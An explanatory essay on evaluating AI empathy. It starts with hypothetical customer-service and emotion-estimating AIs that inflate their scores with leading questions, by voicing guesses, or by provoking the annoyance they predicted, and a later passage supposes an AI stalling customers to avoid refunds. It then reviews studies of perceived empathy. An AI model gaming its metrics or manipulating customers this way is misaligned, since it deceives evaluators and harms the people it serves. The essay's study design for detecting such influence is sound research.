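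Suppose a customer-service AI earns a point whenever a customer says at the end that they feel satisfied. It solves 60% of problems. Of the customers whose problem it solves, 90% say they are satisfied, and so do 20% of the others, out of politeness. Its score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Now suppose it starts ending each conversation with "I'm so glad we sorted that out! You're happy with everything, aren't you?", and this persuades 60% of the customers with unsolved problems to say yes. Its score rises to 0.78, although the service hasn't improved. To reach 0.78 without the leading question, it would have to solve about 83% of problems.

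This AI's task is to satisfy customers, but an AI whose only task is to estimate feelings has a similar incentive. Suppose its guesses match what people would say unprompted half the time. If it tells people its guess ("You sound frustrated") before they say how they feel, and 30% of the people it misjudged agree with it, its measured accuracy rises from 50% to 65%.

The AI could also make its guesses true. The operators had the most control over negative endings, so an AI that predicts annoyance and then gives obstructive replies will often be right. Better self-reports, or even a perfect reference measurement, can't prevent this, because the customers really are annoyed.

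Researchers should therefore collect the self-report before the person hears the AI's estimate, through a channel the AI can't affect. They can check for influence by telling a random half of participants the estimate before asking everyone how they feel. If the estimates match that half's reports much better than the other half's, the AI is influencing what people say. To keep the AI from making its own guesses come true, researchers could have it make estimates from recordings of conversations it took no part in.

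### Seeming empathic

Many studies measure how empathic AI's replies seem but are reported as evidence that AI understands feelings. In Lee, Suh and colleagues' *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), raters read posts about problems at work, at home or in relationships, and replies to them from several language models and a research assistant trained in psychology. The raters consistently rated the models' replies as more empathic.

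But the raters had not written the posts, so they couldn't know whether a reply was right about the author. Suppose someone writes about their divorce and feels mostly relieved. A warm reply about their heartbreak may impress outsiders even though it is wrong about how the person feels.

Medical studies have the same limitation. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, most of which found that language models' answers seemed at least as empathic as physicians'. In the most striking study, clinicians compared answers to 195 questions from an online forum and rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, but only 4.6% of the physicians'. In another, 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.70. These ratings matter if the aim is to make patients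 feel cared for, but they don't test whether ChatGPT could tell which patients were frightened.

Language models can also judge people's empathy. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a study of 200 text conversations in which one person supported another. The study measured how closely the models agreed with experts about how well the supporter communicated.

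Emotional intelligence tests also don't measure accuracy about real people, so whether scores predict that accuracy needs separate testing. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. Hodges and colleagues report that, in the few studies that measured both, people's scores on common tests of reading nonverbal cues were unrelated to how accurately they judged a real person's thoughts and feelings.

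People's opinions of their own empathy can also be misleading. *Not As Good as You Think?* found that people who generally felt more positive emotions rated themselves as more empathic but did worse on the slider task.

Being accurate about what people feel doesn't imply being kind to them. Hodges and colleagues compare this accuracy to intelligence, which people can use to distribute healthcare or to take other people's money. A customer-service AI that accurately predicts when a customer is about to give up could use the prediction to offer help, or to stall until the customer stops asking for a refund.

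A single study could measure both accuracy and perceived empathy. Before posting about a problem, people would privately write down what they feel. Researchers would compare this record with what each reply states or implies about those feelings, and separately ask outsiders to rate how empathic the reply seems. The most useful cases would be those where most readers misjudge the poster's feelings, as with the relieved divorcee. If an AI's replies repeated the readers' mistake in those cases and still seemed empathic, its high ratings would be evidence that it can predict what readers expect, but poor evidence that it knows how the poster feels.
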